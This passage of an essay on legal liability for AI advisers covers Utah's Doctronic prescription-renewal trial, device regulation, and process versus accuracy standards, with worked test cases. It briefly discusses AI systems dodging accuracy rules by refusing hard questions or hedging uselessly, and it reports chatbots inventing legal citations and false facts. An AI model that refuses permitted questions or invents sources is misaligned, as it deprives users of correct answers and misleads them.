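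At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would not immediately approve about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. Some of these 22 may only have needed another question, so they should not all be counted as injuries. But the 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts and so could not object to renewals the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

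The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits such as fewer missed doses. Because a doctor approved each prescription, these findings are only indirect evidence about what would happen without that approval.

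Doctronic has also said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal, that figure comes from a study that compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations and whose authors include both Doctronic founders. The 91% figure from Utah is more relevant because it concerns renewals.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with its system, but sets no minimum rate. For a second company, Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short if the state measured agreement in the same way. A numerical threshold like Legion's brings the trial closer to judging accuracy, though it measures agreement with doctors, who can also be wrong.

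### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company complies with the agreement. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided, if she had no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the FSMB's position, although Doctronic's proposal cites the FSMB in support of the trial. Patients keep their right to sue.

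Doctronic told Fortune that its malpractice policy covers the AI and ensures the law will hold the AI to the same standards as a doctor. A policy can help compensate a patient, but it doesn't determine whether the company is liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to court. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants to the programme provide an insurance policy before the state finalises their terms. But Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum amount of cover.

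The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's suspension. The state refused the next day, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the trial was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That answers the objection to the first phase, but the board was worried about the trial's eventual aim of prescriptions without a doctor's oversight. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

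Utah can suspend only its own rules. The federal exclusion for decision-support software does not cover software that decides on a patient's treatment without a clinician, so the FDA could probably treat Doctronic's system as a medical device. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Mello thought most of the drugs were low-risk but warned that a limited trial could quickly lead to much wider use. In October 2026 Utah approved three more trials, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these systems could eventually work without human review. A first prescription is a harder decision than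 a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug and no one yet knows whether the patient tolerates it.

### The drug question in a hospital

Suppose a pharmacist in an American hospital uses an AI tool to check whether a patient can take two drugs together. The FDA cites software that shows professionals known drug interactions as an example of a product that can avoid device regulation. The tool should link to a trusted, current source so that the pharmacist can check the answer. If it only displays "safe" without giving a basis, it probably fails the fourth condition and counts as a device.

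If the tool avoids device regulation, the FDA doesn't check how many interactions the tool misses before the hospital buys it. The hospital has to test it, and the pharmacist has to use it with reasonable care. If the tool misses an interaction that the linked reference lists, and she never opens the reference, a court or her licensing board may find her careless. If the reference omits the interaction too, she has probably met her duty.

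A tool used in a German hospital to check the patient's own medicines and test results would probably need a notified body's assessment before sale. The maker would have to provide clinical evidence and monitor the tool's performance afterwards. The pharmacist would still have to use it carefully, because approval does not show that every answer is right.

### The drug question put to a chatbot

A patient who uses an app to check medicines at home has no pharmacist to review its answer. In the United States, such an app is likely to count as a medical device if a company sells it, because the exclusion for decision support does not cover advice to patients. However, the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some software it considers low-risk.

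A general chatbot is harder to classify because device law depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. The MHRA takes a similar approach in Great Britain. The provider can argue that its chatbot offers general information and that nobody should use it for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer may not keep the chatbot outside device law if the provider also advertises it as a way to manage medicines. Without such advertising, a specialised medical app may need evidence of its performance while the chatbot needs none, even if both give the patient the same answer.

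Most of the other rules do not help him either. A medical board cannot discipline a chatbot, and the federal rule on discrimination does not cover a provider just because people ask its chatbot about their health. California prohibits the chatbot from posing as a licensed clinician but lets it answer his question.

Now suppose he takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and has started taking ibuprofen for his back. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. If he renews the apixaban through the Utah trial, the system has to ask about his other medicines, and in the first phase a doctor reviews its decision. He could instead ask a general chatbot whether he can keep taking both. Its provider may have built in similar questions and warnings, but these medical rules probably don't require it to.

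## Which standard fits which kind of advice

Regulators often mix the two standards. The UK's Consumer Duty, for example, covers both a firm's procedures and what happens to its customers. A court or legislature could instead apply a single standard to all AI advice, and there are serious arguments for either one.

### The case for judging only the process

1. *It is unfair to hold advisers responsible for errors they could not have prevented.* But an injured patient could not have prevented the error either, and somebody has to bear the loss. The Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom-book case, describes strict liability as "not a question of fault" but a decision about how society distributes certain costs. Defenders of process duties reply that the law needs a good reason to move a loss from one blameless party to another. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing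 the Future*, argues that people can cover unexpected losses from AI more efficiently with their own insurance. That is realistic for medical bills, but the woman of 62 would struggle to insure herself against choosing the wrong pension option.

2. *A court can tell whether an adviser was careful.* With AI, the provider holds most of the evidence and may have recorded very little. Yao replies that courts can look for specific features, such as visible sources, a confirmation step before serious actions, and logs that reveal tampering. If the logs are missing, the court can count that against whoever controlled them. This helps, though it is easier to confirm that a feature exists than that it works.

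3. *Careful work produces better advice.* It often does, but a system can be diligently made and still unreliable. Suppose a provider tests its drug checker, keeps full logs and corrects every fault it can, yet the checker still misses 2% of listed interactions. If patients ask about 10,000 dangerous combinations, it misses 200, and those patients get nothing under a process duty. The usual reply is that a provider who knows about the misses and keeps selling the checker is no longer careful. That is right if someone could build a safer one. If nobody can, and the checker is still much better than nothing, selling it is reasonable and the 200 patients remain uncompensated.

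Extra checking can make advice worse. In Wei and colleagues' model of doctors and AI, a doctor who reviews a system's conclusions catches some errors but also rejects some correct conclusions. Suppose the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor catches 60% of its errors but rejects 5% of its correct conclusions. She prevents 30 errors and adds about 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 68.

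### The case for judging only the answers

1. *Clients want correct answers, and the adviser's care matters only because it helps to produce them.* The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answer to the pension question on the day the woman asks it. A defender of accuracy could judge a thousand recommendations together, or judge only the facts in each. But the thousand outcomes would take decades to arrive, and the facts leave out the recommendation she asked for.

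2. *Outsiders can judge an answer more easily than hidden work.* This is true of a listed drug interaction. But a correct conclusion may rest on invented sources, which can harm anyone who relies on them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had filed judgments invented by ChatGPT and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. One can reply that each citation is itself a claim that is true or false. That saves the premise, but it also gives providers a reason to offer no sources at all.

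3. *The provider is in the best position to prevent errors and spread the cost of the rest.* Unfortunately, it can also prevent errors by refusing to answer. Suppose a system makes one error in 900 easy questions and ten in 100 hard ones. If it refuses the hard questions, its errors fall from 11 to one, but 90 people lose a correct answer. It could also hedge by telling everyone that their drugs "may interact", which is never false and rarely useful. A note in the First Circuit's *Brown v. United States* (1986) raises a similar worry about buoys that mark shipwrecks. If the coast guard can afford only one buoy and might owe heavy damages for not placing three, an official may play safe and place none. A defender of accuracy could reply that the rule should penalise refusals too. But some refusals are sensible, so someone would have to decide which were reasonable, and that means judging conduct.

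### Five ways to combine them

One mixed rule would make providers strictly responsible for checkable facts but require only diligence for judgements. American securities law roughly follows this rule for companies that sell shares to the public. A company is liable for misstating an important fact in its registration statement, however careful it was. Opinions are treated more leniently. Investors sued Omnicare, a pharmacy company, after it said it believed its contracts were lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion is not misleading just because the company knows "some fact cutting the other way". But a company can be liable for leaving out important facts about its inquiry if they conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* explains. By the same reasoning,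 "I think you should keep your pension" would not break the mixed rule just because the woman died early. The advice might break it if the system implied that it had read her scheme's rules when it had not.

*Brown* also treats facts and predictions differently. In November 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after a forecast of good weather. A storm sank one, and four men from the two boats died. The trial judge awarded damages to the men's families because the government had not replaced a weather buoy whose wind readings were unreliable. The First Circuit reversed the award, contrasting a failed forecast with a false statement of fact, such as listing a lighthouse as working when its light is out. But the decision rests on the government's immunity for discretionary choices, so it would offer little protection to a private company that forecast carelessly.

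Two recent decisions show how hard it can be to apply strict responsibility to factual claims made by chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in Hamm, Germany, where a cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely called its two doctors specialists. The court held the doctors, who ran the company, responsible and banned the claims, but allowed an appeal. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a December 2025 case in the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, where a general-purpose chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court ruled against him and held that providers do not have to guarantee accuracy.

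The courts applied different laws, but the facts differed too. A clinic can easily check what its chatbot tells people about its own doctors, whereas the provider of a general chatbot can't check every fact its chatbot might state. Strict responsibility for facts is therefore easier to justify for a narrow tool, such as a drug checker.

Under another rule, courts would presume that a provider was careless if its system gave a clearly wrong answer. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw this inference from obvious malfunctions. Dickinson points out that courts already have a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which proved useful in litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly. Sixth Tone reports that in Hangzhou the user still had to prove both fault and actual harm.

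Whether it is fair to presume that a mistake came from carelessness depends on how often careful providers make the same mistake. Suppose one drug checker in ten is carelessly made, and all of them answer the same number of questions. If the careless ones miss 20 interactions in 1,000 and the careful ones miss one, 69% of all misses come from careless checkers. If the careful ones miss ten, only 18% do, and the presumption would usually be wrong.

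A safe harbour would protect providers that follow a stated procedure and document it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers could defend themselves by following an accepted industry standard, but only if the standard survives "logical scrutiny", as *Bolitho* requires of medical practice. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, advises providers to keep records ready for litigation, including incident logs and past versions of their warnings to users. A safe harbour would tell a small company what it has to do. But AI changes so quickly that the procedure could soon be out of date, and providers would have little reason to do more than it requires.

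A legislature could also combine a minimum standard of accuracy with a duty of care in each case. The Hangzhou court came close to this. CTILS reports that providers must use standard technical measures to reach the market's average reliability, and must meet higher requirements in fields such as healthcare. But the court cited the provider's safeguards and official safety assessment, not a measured error rate. A fixed limit, such as one missed interaction in 1,000, would be clearer. Every system could meet that limit, unlike the average in Diamantis's test.

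The last option is strict liability backed by insurance or a compensation fund. Dickinson describes two such proposals, neither about advice. David Vladeck would apply strict liability to fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault, and Matthew Wansley would apply it whenever an automated vehicle crashes, whether or not its operator made a mistake. Insurance would spread the cost, and a fund could pay when the company responsible is bankrupt.

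Insurers have started to sell cover for AI liability. Yao suggests charging less for systems with better safeguards, because a provider has less reason to improve if its premium never changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability would hold back the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

### Six test cases

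These invented cases show where the rules differ:

- **Pension:** An adviser tells the woman of 62 to take the £250,000 without asking about her health or debts. Its provider never tested whether it asks. She runs out of money at 83.
- **Drug:** A provider has tested its checker thoroughly, but the checker misses an interaction that every reference lists. The patient is injured.
- **Invented sources:** An adviser gives a tenant the correct legal deadline but supports it with two judgments that don't exist. The provider had no check for this. The tenant cites them in court and has to pay £500 in costs.
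- **Failed forecast:** After thorough research, an adviser gives a fund an 80% chance of beating inflation over ten years. The fund falls behind, and the client loses money.
- **One group:** A system that recommends doses is safer than doctors on average but more dangerous for people with kidney disease. Its provider checked only the average. A patient with kidney disease is injured.
- **Trusted source:** A checker correctly reports what the standard references contain, but they all omit a dangerous interaction. The patient is injured.

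The table shows whether the provider, its insurer or a fund has to pay. It treats financial losses like injuries. "Accuracy alone" judges the adviser's conclusion but not its sources, and counts a recommendation or forecast as wrong if it turns out badly. The safe harbour requires providers to make sure their systems ask about health and cite real sources.

| Rule | Pension | Drug | Invented sources | Failed forecast | One group | Trusted source |
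|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process alone | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Accuracy alone | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Strict for facts, diligence for judgements | Pays | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| Presumption of carelessness | Pays | Depends on proof of care | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Safe harbour | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay | Depends on the procedure | Doesn't pay |
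| Minimum accuracy plus care | Pays | Depends on the error rate | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Strict liability with insurance or a fund | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

### Why the verdicts differ

The woman with the pension wins under every rule because the advice was careless and turned out badly. If it hadn't turned out badly, she would have had no loss to claim for.

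The drug case is the clearest argument against judging advisers on diligence alone. Every reference had the correct answer, but under that standard the patient gets no compensation because the provider had tested its checker well. Holding the provider responsible for factual errors, however careful it was, seems better here. The patient could have protected himself only by doing the checker's job, and a good checker makes such errors rarely enough for the provider to compensate for them.

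Failed forecasts are the best argument against judging advisers on accuracy alone. If advisers had to compensate clients for every failed forecast, one who correctly gives 80% odds would still have to compensate one client in five. It would be fairer to judge many forecasts together. If only 650 of 1,000 forecasts given 80% odds come true, the adviser is probably overconfident, unless one market crash caused most of the failures.

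In the case of the invented sources, judging the answer on accuracy alone would leave out the part that caused the harm. The provider also can't plausibly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Restrepo and colleagues argue that lawyers should treat invented citations as a foreseeable engineering risk, and the same reasoning applies even more strongly to the company that built the system.

Suppose doctors harm 5 in 1,000 patients, both with and without kidney disease, while the dosing system harms 2 in 1,000 patients without the disease and 12 in 1,000 with it. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have kidney disease, doctors would harm 50 and the system 30, so the system would meet an overall limit of 5 in 1,000. But it should refuse to answer for patients with kidney disease, because referring them all to a doctor would reduce the total harmed to 23. A minimum standard should therefore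 apply to each large group separately, and a safe harbour should require providers to test for differences between groups.

The hardest case is when an adviser relies on a trusted source that turns out to be wrong. The two Ninth Circuit decisions about aeronautical charts support making the provider pay. According to *Spatial Products* (2008), a summary of *Brocklesby*, Jeppesen's manual told its staff to research the government's procedures, so the company had some chance of finding the error and asking for a correction. The aviation magazine *Flying* describes another error that stayed on a government chart for four editions but never appeared on Jeppesen's, probably because Jeppesen used software to look for inconsistencies. The provider of a drug checker could likewise compare several references and look for gaps.

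If every reference has the same gap, comparing them won't reveal it, and strict liability would mainly spread the loss, which may still be worthwhile. If such gaps injure two patients per million answers, and compensation is £100,000 per patient, covering the injuries costs 20p an answer. But *Brocklesby* also relied on an earlier ruling that mass-produced charts differ from data supplied under an individually tailored service. An AI adviser resembles both, because one system serves everyone but writes a separate answer for each user.

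### What should decide the choice

The standard should depend mainly on whether anyone can check the answer. If a reliable reference gives the answer, as it usually does for drug interactions, the provider should normally be responsible for getting it right. If competent experts would disagree, as they might about the pension, a court should ask whether the adviser obtained the relevant facts, compared the options and was honest about the uncertainty.

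For a duty of result to work, it must also be possible to check the answer soon enough. A pharmacist can check an answer about a drug the same day, so the provider can correct any error before it harms many others. But if the duty takes twenty years to enforce, as it might for the pension answer, it gives today's engineers little reason to be careful.

Reviewers also need many similar cases to tell whether a system meets an error limit. Suppose a system advises 50 people a year about a rare disease and gets 4% of its answers wrong. It has a 13% chance of making no errors that year, so a year without errors proves little. For rare questions, reviewers have to examine how the system reached its answers, even if they can check the answers themselves.

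The right standard also depends on who can see how the system works. A hospital can negotiate access to logs, test the system and promise its patients careful use. Someone using a chatbot at home can do none of this, so a duty of diligence is much less useful to them. A presumption of carelessness would help if the answer was clearly wrong, because the provider would then have to produce its evidence.

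Finally, the choice of standard depends partly on who can bear the loss. A charge of 20p an answer would hardly affect a hospital's drug checker, but it might lead the provider of a free chatbot to stop it from discussing medicines. In the earlier pension example, the charge was £10,000 a client, which few people would pay.

These considerations can conflict. A dose for someone with a rare kidney disease may be easy to check, but there may be too few similar cases to measure the system's accuracy. Both standards can also apply to one conversation. If the woman's adviser wrongly tells her that her pension does not rise with prices, the provider should be responsible for the error even if it tested the system well. But if the adviser gets the facts right, asks about her health and recommends keeping the pension, the provider should not have to pay if she dies at 66.
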